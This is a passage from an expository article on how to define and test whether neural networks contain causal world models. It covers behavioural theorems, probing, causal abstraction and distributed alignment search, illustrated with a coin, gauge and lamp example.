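Of the two, only the coin's setting makes a difference to the switch, so the coin affects the lamp and the gauge does not. In a larger system, researchers would force every variable except one, so that any remaining influence on that variable must be direct. They would start with the variables that the payoff depends on and work backwards through their causes. At every stage, they only need to see the agent's decision.

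This doesn't contradict the causal hierarchy theorem, because decisions made after interventions carry information about interventions. They carry none about counterfactuals, the next level of the hierarchy. In the programs with Y := U and Y := X xor U, the best bets on Y are identical under any intervention on X or Y. An agent can therefore satisfy the theorem without knowing what would have happened in a particular past run if X had been different.

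Real agents make mistakes, so the switch may come too early or too late. In the lamp example, a wrong call loses |4qp − 1| points on average. If the bettor's regret is at most 0.1 points, the switch must fall between q = 0.45 and q = 0.55, and researchers would estimate p to be between 0.45 and 0.56. Richens and Everitt proved that in general the errors grow in proportion to the regret, for small regret. Their procedure may then miss weak causal arrows, but it does not add false ones. With larger regret, the procedure becomes uninformative. A bettor who may lose up to 0.375 points could switch at 0.31, exactly like one who confuses forcing the gauge with seeing it.

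They also ran the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated worlds, each with two hidden variables and a simulated agent. Even when the allowed regret was 30% of the difference in payoff between the two decisions, the procedure found the right causal structure about 90% of the time. The agents were simulated by calculating the best decision and sometimes replacing it with a worse one that stayed within the regret limit, so the test did not involve trained networks.

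The theorem does not explain how an agent could acquire such good policies. An agent that has only seen runs in which X and Y match can't know which one copies the other, so it can't reliably bet on Y after somebody forces X. Richens and Everitt conclude that learning to adapt to such changes involves a hidden causal discovery problem. If the training data and any further assumptions don't determine the causal structure, no training method can guarantee good decisions.

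### Recovering the effects of actions from goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the agent's goals instead. The environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. The agent chooses an action, and fixed probabilities determine which state comes next. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other. A goal is either one sequence of steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. The number of steps is the goal's depth.

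The theorem assumes that for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The agent's policy then determines an estimate P̂ of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

This procedure also relies on finding the point where the agent's choice switches. Suppose that pulling a lever lights a lamp with probability 0.7. Researchers offer the agent two possible goals for 100 pulls: the lamp lights at most r times, or it lights more than r times. They set up the task so that the agent has to commit to one goal and its actions show which one it chose. "More than r" is the better choice when r is 50, but "at most r" is better when r is 90. A perfect agent switches when r reaches 70, the median number of times the lamp lights, so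 researchers can infer the probability of 0.7 from the switch.

For P = 0.7 and n = 100, the formula limits the error to about 0.065 for a perfect agent and 0.092 for an agent that succeeds only half as often as the best possible one. If n is 10,000, the second agent's limit falls to about 0.009, so an agent that often fails can still reveal an accurate model if its goals are long enough. The limit is less informative for rare events. If P is 0.001 and n is 100, even a perfect agent's limit is more than four times P, so the agent may know almost nothing about events that rare.

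Agents whose goals concern only the next step don't need a model of this kind. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect behaviour on such goals reveals nothing about how likely any single outcome is. An agent can pick whichever of two buttons is more likely to light a lamp without representing how likely either one is to light it.

They also tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the formula gave no guarantee. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This is encouraging for using the procedure on real agents, which also fail at some things, though the test environment was very small.

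The recovered model contains less causal information than the one from 2024. It gives the effects of the agent's own actions, but it usually doesn't determine the direction of the arrows between variables at the same moment. If a state includes both a disease and a symptom, almost any transition probabilities are consistent with an arrow in either direction between them. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the old one.

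### Extensions and objections

Other researchers have since relaxed several of the assumptions. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extended the 2024 theorem to agents whose actions change their environment, such as a robot in a factory. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the 2025 theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and choose partly at random, showing that randomness does not let an agent avoid learning about its environment. Cifuentes also weakened the assumption about how general the agent must be.

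The requirement that an agent perform well on every goal is harder to defend. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves there is an obstacle to any such universal guarantee. According to the paper, an agent's behaviour requires an accurate model only of certain transitions between states, and the model implied elsewhere may be badly wrong. The paper offers a way to certify the accurate parts by testing a small set of goals. The 2026 result fits the 2025 proof, since Richens and colleagues note that their argument uses only a small subset of the goals in their definition. It also means that an agent may have a world model of only some parts of a world.

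Both theorems also assume that the agent receives an explicit description of the change or the goal. Researchers recover the model by varying this description and observing how the policy changes. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) removes the description, so the agent has only its own experience, and any information about which world it is in must be in its memory. This is closer to the situation of an agent placed somewhere new without an explanation.

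### What "contains a model" means here

Researchers use "world model" for anything from a predictor of the next state to a system that generates observations and actions together, as Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*. The term has a precise but modest meaning in the theorems. Richens and Everitt call a good enough policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model because anyone with the policy could calculate the model from it.

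That calculation happens outside the agent. In the lamp example, the researchers chose the interventions, knew the payoffs and solved the equation for p. The bettor only called "lit" or "dark". The researchers could recover the same 0.5 from a printed list of the right call for every intervention, even though 0.5 appears nowhere on the list.

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, but doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. They add that a capable agent's activations must encode the model too, since the policy is a function of the activations. This is true, but the same reasoning applies to any program that produces the policy, including one that looks up every action in a table. The argument doesn't locate the model in any layer or show that the network has separate parts for the coin, the gauge and the lamp.

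They also see an advantage in working from behaviour, because their procedure needs no access to a network's weights and works on any agent that meets the assumptions. They warn that interpretability research may be circular if it assumes that an agent will respond consistently to changes in its internal model, because an agent that responds this way must already have a causal model. The warning applies to researchers who assume this consistency, but researchers can instead test for it by changing an activation and measuring what happens.

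### The robustness definition

The 2024 theorem suggests a way to define having a causal model by behaviour alone. Choose a task, a set Σ of interventions and a tolerance δ. Under the robustness definition, a network has a causal model of its environment if, for every intervention σ in Σ, its regret is at most δ when it knows that σ has occurred:

E[payoff of the network's policy after σ] ≥ E[payoff of the best policy after σ] − δ

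A network can pass by memorising one answer if Σ contains a single intervention, and it may pass by guessing if δ is large. But if Σ contains every mixture of local interventions and δ is small, then under the theorem's other assumptions the network's behaviour determines an approximate causal model.

Suppose the lookup network and the adjusting network, which both answered 0.5 when somebody forced the gauge to 1, take the bettor's place. If the lookup network has only one entry, it fails when somebody forces the coin instead of the gauge. Under the definition, it correctly counts as having no causal model.

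A lookup network with a bigger table can meet the definition. The table doesn't have to list all of the infinitely many possible values of q, because the definition allows a tolerance, δ. Suppose that the table stores the best call for q = 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, and the network rounds q to the nearest entry. It then makes a wrong call only when q is close to the value where the best call changes, and a wrong call there loses at most 0.02 points. The network therefore meets the definition for these bets whenever δ is 0.02 or more, with 101 entries for each intervention that somebody might mix with forcing the lamp off. With many variables the table would be too large to store, but the definition does not exclude tables.

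The adjusting network might even do worse than a big enough table. If it can only calculate the effects of forcing the gauge, it fails when somebody forces the coin, while the table still passes. Richens and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with their approach. An agent may have learned a good model of its world and still act badly because it makes mistakes in planning. A probe of its activations might then find knowledge that can't be inferred from its behaviour.

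## Definitions based on what a network represents

Under the representation definition, a network has a causal model if its activations encode one and its outputs depend on that model. "Encode" is hard to define because researchers can calculate a causal model from a long enough list of an agent's bets, so in a loose sense the list encodes the model too. A useful definition has to limit how much of the calculation researchers may do themselves when they extract a model from the activations.

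### A network's model of the world

Li and colleagues' definition of a world model, which grew out of work with probes, includes a limit of this kind. Suppose a network is given a story in which a coin starts heads up. Ann and Ben each either turn it over or leave it alone. If it ends heads up, a lamp lights. Carl, who can't see the lamp, guesses whether it is lit. The network's task is to determine whether Carl is right.

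The definition has five ingredients:

1. The world, W, contains everything that happens, including how the coin ends up.
2. The observation function, α, turns the world into the network's input. Here the input is the text of the story, which reports who turned the coin over and what Carl guessed, but not how the coin ended up.
3. The network turns the input into an output. Researchers split it at a middle layer. The first stage, f₁, leads from the input to the activations in that layer, and the second stage, f₂, leads from there to the output.
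4. The model, M, is a simplified version of the world. Here it has two entries, the coin's final side and Carl's guess. A function φ gives the correct M for each state of the world.
5. A simple function, g, reads M from the activations. It is often a linear probe, which can only add up activations with fixed weights.

```
input ----f₁----> activations ----f₂----> output
  ^                    |
  | α                  | g
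  |                    v
world -------φ-------> M
```

Two routes lead from the world to M. One goes there directly, through φ. The other goes through the story, the first stage of the network and the probe. The network contains the world model if both routes always give the same result:

φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))) for every w in W

Real networks rarely satisfy an equation like this exactly, so Li and colleagues accept a good approximation. They add that an approximate match may mean the network combines a world model with rules of thumb. Their example is a network that learned to play the board game Othello from lists of moves. Its activations contained the state of the board, but later studies found that it also used brittle shortcuts.

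Both g and φ have to be simple. Otherwise researchers could pick any g and define φ as whatever came out of it, and every network would count as containing a world model. A complicated enough g could also work out for itself how the coin ended up, even if the activations held only a copy of the story. For φ, which starts from the real world, "simple" may just mean that a person can understand and apply the description.

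### Learned, emergent and causal models

The two routes can agree in uninteresting cases even when both functions are simple, so Li and colleagues add further conditions for a world model to count as nontrivial.

A world model is *learned* if no simple function could have read it directly from the input. Carl's guess is a word in the story, so finding it in the activations shows little about what the network computes. The coin's final side is harder to read from the input. It is heads if Ann and Ben both turned the coin over or neither did, and no weighted sum of "Ann turned it" and "Ben turned it" can separate those two cases from the others. If a linear probe can read the final side from the activations, the network has done part of the computation.

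Researchers can easily miss that a network fails this condition. Counts of which words appear near each other already contain rough linear representations of many facts about the world, including some geography. Language models have linear representations of places and dates in their activations, but Li and colleagues say that more work is needed to show that the models learned them in this sense. One check is to replace the first stage of the network with a random function and train the probe again. If the new probe does just as well, the network's training contributed nothing.

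A world model is *emergent* if no simple function can compute it from the network's output. This excludes tasks that practically force the network to represent the thing being modeled. If the network had to say whether the lamp was lit, its answer would reveal the coin's final side, because the lamp always matches the coin. Knowing that Carl is right reveals nothing about the coin if he guesses "lit" and "dark" equally often. "Emergent" here does not refer to how suddenly an ability appears during training.

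A world model is *causal* if the rest of the network uses it. This excludes a model stored in one part of the activations when the second stage uses only another part. In the strongest version, M alone determines the output, so there is a function φ₂ with f₂(activations) = φ₂(M). The network in the story could meet this condition by comparing the two entries in its world model. If researchers then changed the coin's entry from heads to tails and left the entry for Carl's guess alone, the network's answer would have to switch.

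For a large language model, Li and colleagues expect only a weaker version, in which M determines one aspect of the output. They describe a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One neuron tracked whether the review was positive. Changing its value could make the generated text positive or negative, though the neuron alone could not determine the next character. A model may also be *local*, meaning that it works only for some states of the world. They speculate that this is the most we can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

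If the network uses a model, mistakes in the model should explain mistakes in its answers. For example, if the network misreads what Ben did and stores tails instead of heads, it will judge Carl's guess as though the lamp were dark. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a similar case, in which a network wrongly treats two inputs as the same, and argues that it is natural to call this misrepresentation.

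### What a causal model needs besides states

The network in the story could meet all of these conditions and still fail if somebody unplugged the lamp. It needs to represent only how the coin ended up, and can then judge Carl's guess as if the lamp always followed the coin. Li and colleagues deliberately leave the effects of actions to future work. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes a representation, which turns observations into usable variables, from a causal model, which specifies the mechanisms that make it possible to analyse interventions. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) also separates a system's state from its dynamics, the rules by which actions change the state.

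To predict the effect of an intervention, a network must store which variable copies which, as well as their current values. Suppose a gauge and a lamp always match. Forcing the gauge to a new value changes the lamp only if the lamp copies the gauge. A network that stores only "gauge 1, lamp lit" therefore can't predict what forcing the gauge would do.

To cover causal reasoning, M therefore has to include mechanisms as well as states, and it has to change correctly when somebody intervenes. We can write the second requirement as another pair of routes that must agree. For every intervention σ,

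g(f₁(α(σ(w)))) = σ_M(g(f₁(α(w))))

On the left, somebody intervenes in the world, and researchers then read M from the network. On the right, researchers read M first and then make the matching change to M themselves, such as replacing the gauge's mechanism with "always 1". *Self-Evolving Cognitive Framework via Causal World Modeling for Embodied Scientific Intelligence* (2026) similarly defines a causal world model as a learned approximation of a structural causal model, and treats actions as interventions on it.

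In the original example of the coin, the gauge and the lamp, researchers could train probes to read off the probabilities that the network currently assigns to each variable. They would add one of the statements below to the description of the system. A network with a correct causal model should then have these values in its activations:

| Added statement | Coin shows heads | Gauge shows 1 | Lamp is lit |
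|---|---|---|---|
| The gauge shows 1. | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Somebody forces the gauge to 1. | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Somebody forces the coin to heads. | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| The lamp is lit. | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Somebody forces the lamp on. | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The last row distinguishes a probe for the coin from a probe for the lamp, which can't be done without interventions. A network that treats forcing a value the same as observing it would give 0.8 in the second row instead of the correct 0.5.

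Numbers that the network has to calculate are better evidence than numbers it could copy from the prompt. If the prompt states that the gauge agrees with the coin 80% of the time, finding 0.8 in the activations may only show that the network copied it. A better test would use a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7. Seeing the gauge at 1 then raises the probability of heads to about 0.9, which the network has to calculate because the prompt doesn't mention it.

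A network could produce a correct set of probabilities from stored results, so researchers also have to change a mechanism. Suppose they find where the network encodes the gauge's reliability and change the value from 0.8 to 0.9. If the network has a causal model and uses it, its answers should change to match the updated table, where every 0.8 becomes 0.9 and every 0.5 and 1 stays the same.

Counterfactuals require one more entry, for the noise. If the gauge showed 1 and the lamp was lit, the gauge must have matched the coin in that run. Had somebody forced the coin to tails, the gauge would have shown 0. To work this out, the network has to represent whether the gauge was accurate in that run, as well as how often it is accurate.

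Researchers may have to look for a causal model in the activations for a particular prompt rather than in the weights. Lange and Kording argue that people build new causal models as they need them. Most people have never seen a balloon land on a porcupine, but they can predict what will happen because they know about needles. A language model that reads about an unfamiliar gauge would have to do something similar.

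### Latent causal probing

A probe may succeed because it has learned to work out the answer itself. In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) propose a way to subtract the probe's contribution. They describe the process that generated the training text as a structural causal model, then test whether the network's activations contain that process's hidden variables, which never appear in the text.

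The researchers trained a transformer with 350 million parameters on a million examples from an artificial world in which a robot moves around an 8×8 grid. Each example shows the grid at the start, the grid at the end and the sequence of commands, such as "move" and "turn right", that led from one to the other. It doesn't show the grids in between, though these could help the network predict the next command. If the robot is one square short of its goal and facing the right way, the next command is probably "move". The trained network wrote correct command sequences for 92.4% of new pairs of start and end grids.

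Jin and Rinard then trained probes to predict the robot's position, its direction and whether it was facing a rock after each command. They also trained probes on labels from a fake world in which "turn right" turns the robot left, "turn left" moves it forward and "move" turns it right. The network had never seen this world, but its rules are just as easy for a probe to learn. If the probe were working out the robot's state by itself, it should do equally well on both sets of labels. Any higher accuracy on the real labels must come from the network's training.

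By the end of training, probes scored higher for the real world than for the fake one in every comparison, but the raw scores were misleading. A probe with two hidden layers scored about 51% on states after 6 to 10 commands and 58% on states after fewer or more commands, yet the real world's advantage was about 15 points for the first group and only 7 for the second. The training examples had shown grids after 6 to 10 commands as end states, whereas for the second group, different rules could have produced the same text. Jin and Rinard call a hidden value "bound" if the data determine it and "free" if they don't.

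The result also depends on the choice of fake world. When Jin and Rinard swapped only "turn right" and "turn left", the advantage was indistinguishable from noise. Swapping these commands usually just mirrors the robot's path, so a probe can easily convert one set of labels into the other.

The example of the coin, gauge and lamp has the same problem. Suppose the training text reports only the gauge and the lamp. The same program with heads and tails swapped would produce the same text, so the text leaves the coin's value free. A probe for heads would work equally well as a probe for tails, and the method would find no difference. Researchers could bind the value by reporting the coin in some of the training text, but they would still need a fake world that did more than swap two labels.

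This also makes the method hard to apply to ordinary text, because researchers have to know what the text would have looked like under different rules. Jin and Rinard say such an alternative may be impossible to construct for some properties, such as a word's part of speech.

These results are good evidence that training on text can lead a network to represent hidden states. However, "causal" in the method's name refers to the effect of the training data on the activations. The probes recover where the robot is, but they would not reveal whether the network has a separate, editable rule for "turn right". A probe's advantage also does not show that later layers use the information.

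### The correspondence definition

Under the representation definition, a network has a causal model if a simple function can recover that model from the network's activations, however they are arranged. The correspondence definition requires the network's own parts to depend on one another as the variables in the world do.

The idea builds on the principle of independent causal mechanisms in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021), which includes Pearl's requirement that each function stay the same when somebody changes another. In the example, the probability of a run splits into three factors:

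P(Z, X, Y) = P(Z) · P(X | Z) · P(Y | Z)

Forcing the gauge replaces only the middle factor.

For a network to match the world in this way, three things have to be true:

- Each variable has its own part of the network, such as a group of neurons or a direction in the activations.
- With the other parts held fixed, changing one part affects another exactly when the first variable is a direct cause of the second, and the effect has the right size.
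- Replacing the computation behind one part leaves the computations behind the others unchanged.

Researchers would therefore have to find one part of the network that represents the coin, one for the gauge and one for the lamp. Changing the coin's part from tails to heads should turn on the lamp's part and make the gauge's part more likely to show 1. Changing the gauge's part should affect neither of the others. If the network simulates individual runs, it also needs some random input to determine when the gauge is wrong.

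Some researchers have tried to build this kind of structure into networks. *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (2019) divides a network into modules that work mostly separately and interact only occasionally. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) uses interchange interventions during training to make a network's internal causes and effects match those of a causal model chosen in advance. Ordinary training for next-word prediction rewards only good predictions, regardless of how the network makes them.

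A match between graphs is weak evidence on its own. The example's graph has one variable that affects two others, and a large network has many activations that affect two later ones. Williams (2025) argues more generally in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that such correspondences are easy to find. He also requires that the network be sensitive to the internal structure and that its success at a task depend on how well that structure matches the world. For example, distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but that would not explain how the frog catches flies.

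Another problem is that the parts of a network trained on text may correspond to patterns in the text rather than to the things the text describes. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and that few people hear about it. A model that still names Warsaw as the capital would be wrong, even though it correctly predicts what people usually write. Researchers could run a similar test with the lamp by using training text that sometimes misreports it in a predictable way, then checking whether the network's lamp part follows the actual lamp or the reports.

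### Why the graph inside can be different

A network can represent a causal graph without its own parts affecting one another in the pattern the graph describes. A printed wiring diagram shows which switch controls which lamp, but the ink for the switch has no effect on the ink for the lamp. A network could store the graph as a list. Three variables allow six possible arrows, so six numbers are enough, with 1 for Z → X and Z → Y and 0 for the other four. A few more could store the coin's probability of heads and the gauge's reliability.

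These numbers don't need to affect one another. Each could depend on the prompt, and a later layer could use them all to calculate the answer. Changing the number for the coin's probability from 0.5 to 0.7 would change the answer but not the other numbers. Such a network would meet the representation definition but not the correspondence definition.

This is why *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* does not assume that the world and a representation have the same graph. Williams's account also allows them to differ, because it only requires relations within the representation to preserve the pattern of relations in the world. For example, cells in a rat's brain that respond to neighbouring places tend to be active together, so their joint activity represents distance in space. By this looser standard, the list of six numbers corresponds to the causal graph if the network uses the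 list to succeed at its task.

Some tasks require a network to have connections that the world lacks. To infer the coin from the gauge, a network has to pass information from the gauge to the coin, opposite to the direction of causation. A network's structure can also differ from the world's because the network reuses weights for similar objects. Lange and Kording note that similar objects, such as cups and bowls, often share causal properties. If a prompt describes ten identical lamps, a network can use the same weights to predict all of them. Changing those weights would change all ten predictions, even though somebody could rewire one real lamp without touching the others.

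In some systems, the direction of the causal arrows depends on the intervention. Lange and Kording describe a ring of dominoes in which each can knock over either neighbour, so the direction of cause and effect around the ring depends on which domino somebody pushes and which way. A network with one fixed set of internal arrows could not match every case.

The correspondence definition is therefore too strict as a general test for having a causal model, though it is still useful for describing one way to have one. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) treats a transformer's internal connections as a causal graph of the transformer's own computation, without claiming that networks naturally form causal models of their training data.

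### Words that make a difference

Neither definition explains how a network could acquire a causal model from text. In *Words as Difference Makers*, Pietsch (2026) argues that training works much like an experiment. To find out which switch controls a light, we flip one switch at a time and watch the light. If the light changes while everything else relevant stays the same, that switch makes a difference. In a language model, the words so far correspond to the switches and the next word corresponds to the light.

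Pietsch's example is the sentence "the English word 'dog' translates to the German 'Hund'". Replacing "German" with "French" or "dog" with "cat" changes the last word, but replacing "word" with "token" does not. A network that gets any of this wrong will make worse predictions on some sentences, and training will gradually correct it. This requires varied text, because if two sentences differ in all three places, nobody can tell which difference changed the last word. Pietsch therefore expects variety in the training data to matter more than repetition, and points out that companies usually remove repeated sentences.

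Another example has the same structure as the coin, the gauge and the lamp. Rain makes a street wet, and when the street is wet, people in raincoats are there 95% of the time. Pietsch argues that a network should learn to ignore the raincoats, because relying on them even slightly would lead to mistakes. It should likewise learn to ignore the gauge if the text always reports the coin, because the coin predicts the lamp perfectly and the gauge adds no information.

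The argument breaks down if the text leaves out the coin. Suppose the lamp is lit in a share y of the runs in which the gauge shows 1, and the network predicts "lit" with probability x. Over N such runs, the standard training loss is

−N·y·ln x − N·(1 − y)·ln(1 − x)

Pietsch shows that this is smallest when x = y. So when y = 0.8, training pushes the network towards 0.8, which is the right answer if the gauge is only observed but not if it is forced to a reading. An experimenter would have to hold the coin fixed. For language models, Pietsch requires only that the words so far determine the next word, or at least its probability. The gauge's reading meets this requirement even though the coin is a hidden common cause.

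Prediction also doesn't reveal the direction of causation. In a text that mentions the lamp before the coin, whether the next word is "heads" depends entirely on whether the lamp is "lit", but forcing the lamp on would not affect the coin. A person who flips a switch knows that the flip came first and from outside the system, while a network trained on descriptions of the result has this information only if the text provides it. Pietsch's account is therefore more convincing as an explanation of how networks learn which words matter. It explains how they learn causes in the world only where the text reports interventions or enough of the common causes.

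In this account, a transformer's embeddings, the vectors it first assigns to tokens, should be similar for words that can replace each other without making a difference, such as "buy" and "purchase". The network can then use what it learns from a sentence with one word in sentences that contain the other. Attention should let the network use words that make a difference even if they appear much earlier. When the network predicts "Hund", for example, it should use "dog" and "German" and largely ignore the choice between "word" and "token".

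Researchers can test both predictions, but confirming them would be only weak evidence for Pietsch's view. Simple counts of neighbouring words also place "buy" near "purchase", and any network that predicts "Hund" reliably has to use "dog" and "German" somehow. Attention patterns can also match the causal structure just because of how the training data are arranged. Varying the training text and checking whether the network changes as Pietsch expects would be more informative.

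For example, researchers could train several networks on reports of the coin, the gauge and the lamp, always in that order. The gauge would disagree with the coin in 0%, 1% or 20% of the reports. They would then use an interchange intervention to swap the gauge's reading for the opposite one. After training with 20% disagreement, the network's prediction about the lamp should barely change. After training with no disagreement, it might change, because nothing in the text would have shown whether the coin or the gauge mattered. Pietsch accepts that training can get stuck on a poor solution, so one network that kept relying on the gauge would not refute the account. If most networks did so despite plenty of varied text, that would be strong evidence against the account.

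## Definitions based on what a network computes

Under the computation definition, a network reasons causally if its internal steps match those of an algorithm for causal inference. A network meets the representation definition if it contains a causal model and uses it, however it gets from the model to an answer.

It is difficult to define when a network matches an algorithm. A network has activations that affect other activations, but no lines of code to compare with the algorithm's, so someone has to decide which activations count as which step. Philosophers faced the same problem when they asked what it takes for a brain, or any other physical object, to carry out a particular computation.

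### When an object carries out a computation

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* traces the debate over what it takes for a physical object to carry out a computation. Early answers only required a way of labelling the object's physical states so that the labels followed the same sequence as the steps of the computation. According to Shagrir, Hilary Putnam proved in 1988 that this standard is much too easy to meet, because every ordinary physical object would carry out every finite automaton, a simple kind of machine with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. John Searle argued in 1992 that, by this standard, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar.

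Any object that keeps changing can be made to match a simple machine if we choose how to label the object's states. Suppose the machine alternates between states A and B. A rock warming in the sun is in a slightly different state every second. If we label its state A in the first and third seconds and B in the second and fourth, the rock also goes through A, B, A, B. Researchers could label a network's activations the same way after watching it answer a question, and claim to have found whatever algorithm they liked.

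Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that an object carries out a computation only if the labels also work in cases that never came up. If the machine would go from state C to state D, the rock needs a state C that would lead to D. If a computation keeps track of several things at once, each needs its own part of the object, and the parts have to affect one another as the computation requires. The rock doesn't carry out the computation because nobody can put it into "state B" and rely on it to move to A.

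A modern version of this answer treats both the network and the algorithm as structural causal models. An algorithm is one because each step computes a value from earlier values, and anyone running it can overwrite a value partway through and see what changes.

### Causal abstraction

Let L be the network, the low-level model, and H the algorithm, the high-level model. Neither contains any noise here. L_i is the network after an intervention i, such as fixing three of its activations, and Run(L_i) is the full list of values that results. Two maps connect the levels:

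- τ translates a full list of the network's values into values of the algorithm's variables;
- ω translates an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm.

H is a causal abstraction of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

For the left side of the equation, researchers intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. For the right side, they translate the intervention into one on the algorithm, then run the algorithm with that change. Choosing an input also counts as an intervention, so the network must give the same answers as the algorithm even when researchers leave its activations unchanged. Li and colleagues' equation for a world model also compared two routes, but those routes started from the world, while these start from an intervention on the network.

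The maps can leave out some of the network's states and interventions, but *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) requires every value and intervention of the algorithm to have at least one counterpart in the network.

Constructive abstraction is a simpler special case. Each variable V of the algorithm has its own group of activations, Π_V, and a function π_V that turns the group's values into a value of V. The groups can't overlap, and activations outside them are ignored. The groups and functions determine τ and ω, because applying each π_V to its own group translates a whole state, or an intervention on whole groups. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that any such match can be broken down into three operations: ignoring some activations, merging others into groups, and treating different values of a group as the same.

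Trained networks rarely keep each variable in separate neurons. Researchers may therefore first describe the activations in new coordinates, without losing information, and then look for a constructive abstraction. They have to agree on which coordinates to allow, since proofs show that without any limit almost every network would match almost every algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* accepts even those matches, however, and sets stricter conditions only for good explanations.

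Under a more precise version of the computation definition, a network reasons causally about a set of questions if some algorithm for causal inference is a constructive abstraction of the network after an allowed change of coordinates.

### A small network that compares two pairs

The same paper gives an example small enough to check by hand. The input is two pairs of numbers, each number 0 or 1, and the correct answer is yes if the numbers match in both pairs or in neither. Psychologists use versions of this task with shapes and faces to study abstract thought in infants and animals.

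The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables:

1. B₁ := 1 if x₁ = x₂, otherwise 0.
2. B₂ := 1 if x₃ = x₄, otherwise 0.
3. C := 1 ("yes") if B₁ = B₂, otherwise 0 ("no").

The network has two hidden layers, h and k, and one output, y. It uses the function ReLU(n), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 - x2)              h2 = ReLU(x2 - x1)
h3 = ReLU(x3 - x4)              h4 = ReLU(x4 - x3)

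k1 = ReLU(h1 + h2 - h3 - h4)    k2 = ReLU(h3 + h4 - h1 - h2)
k3 = ReLU(h1 + h2)              k4 = ReLU(h3 + h4)

y  = ReLU(k1 + k2 - 0.99*k3 - 0.99*k4)
```

An output of 0 means "yes" and anything above 0 means "no". To match the network with the algorithm, we assign h₁ and h₂ to B₁, h₃ and h₄ to B₂, and y to C. B₁ is 1 when h₁ and h₂ are equal, which happens only when both are 0. B₂ is defined the same way using h₃ and h₄. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the algorithm.

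On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the first pair is equal and the second isn't, so the answer should be "no". The network outputs 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which means "no".

For an interchange intervention on the second pair, we need another input, such as (1, 0, 0, 0). Its second pair is equal and its first isn't, so the answer is again "no". We copy h₃ and h₄ from this run into the run on (1, 1, 0, 1). In the algorithm, the matching change replaces B₂ with its value from the second input and keeps B₁ the same. Both are then 1, so the algorithm predicts "yes".

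| Run | h₁ to h₄ | k₁ to k₄ | y | Network | B₁, B₂ | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 1) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | no | 1, 0 | no |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | no | 0, 1 | no |
| First run with h₃ and h₄ from the second | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | yes | 1, 1 | yes |

The prediction holds. Both original answers were "no", so exchanging one finished answer for the other could not have produced this result. Every other swap also gives the predicted answer, because the later layers use only the sums h₁ + h₂ and h₃ + h₄, and each sum is 0 for an equal pair and 1 for an unequal one.

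The −0.99 terms would be unnecessary if the inputs were always 0 or 1. They matter when two unequal pairs differ by different amounts. If the differences are 1 and 3, k₁ + k₂ is 2, and the network would wrongly answer "no" if it didn't subtract 0.99 × 4.

### Distributed alignment search

Nobody designs the layout of a trained network, so researchers have to match an algorithm's variables to the network's activations by experiment. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes the usual strategy as "what-then-where", in which researchers first write down a candidate algorithm and then search the activations for its variables.

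Searching a network neuron by neuron can miss a variable that is there. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with a network that reports whether two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are both 1. Its two neurons are h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂, and it always gives the correct answer by saying "yes" only when they add up to more than 1.8.

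The network's weights rotate the pair (x₁, x₂) by 20 degrees, so h₁ and h₂ each mix the two inputs. Rotating the activations back recovers both inputs exactly. Suppose we run the network on (0, 1) and replace h₁ with its value from a run on (1, 1). If h₁ stored x₁ and h₂ stored x₂, the algorithm would now have 1 for both inputs and output "yes". But the neurons add up to only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs "no". If we instead rotate the activations back, replace the first value, and rotate them forward again, the sum is 1.88 and the network outputs "yes".

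Distributed alignment search learns such a change of coordinates automatically:

1. Choose a variable of the algorithm and two inputs, a base and a source. Run the algorithm on the base with that variable's value taken from the source, and note the answer.
2. Run the network on both inputs and record the activations at one layer, h_base and h_source. Multiply each by a matrix W to get new coordinates.
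3. Replace some of the base's new coordinates with the source's, convert back to ordinary activations, and let the network finish.
4. Compare the network's answer with the algorithm's, and adjust W slightly to bring them closer. The network's own weights stay fixed.
5. Repeat for many pairs of inputs, then test the final W on new pairs.

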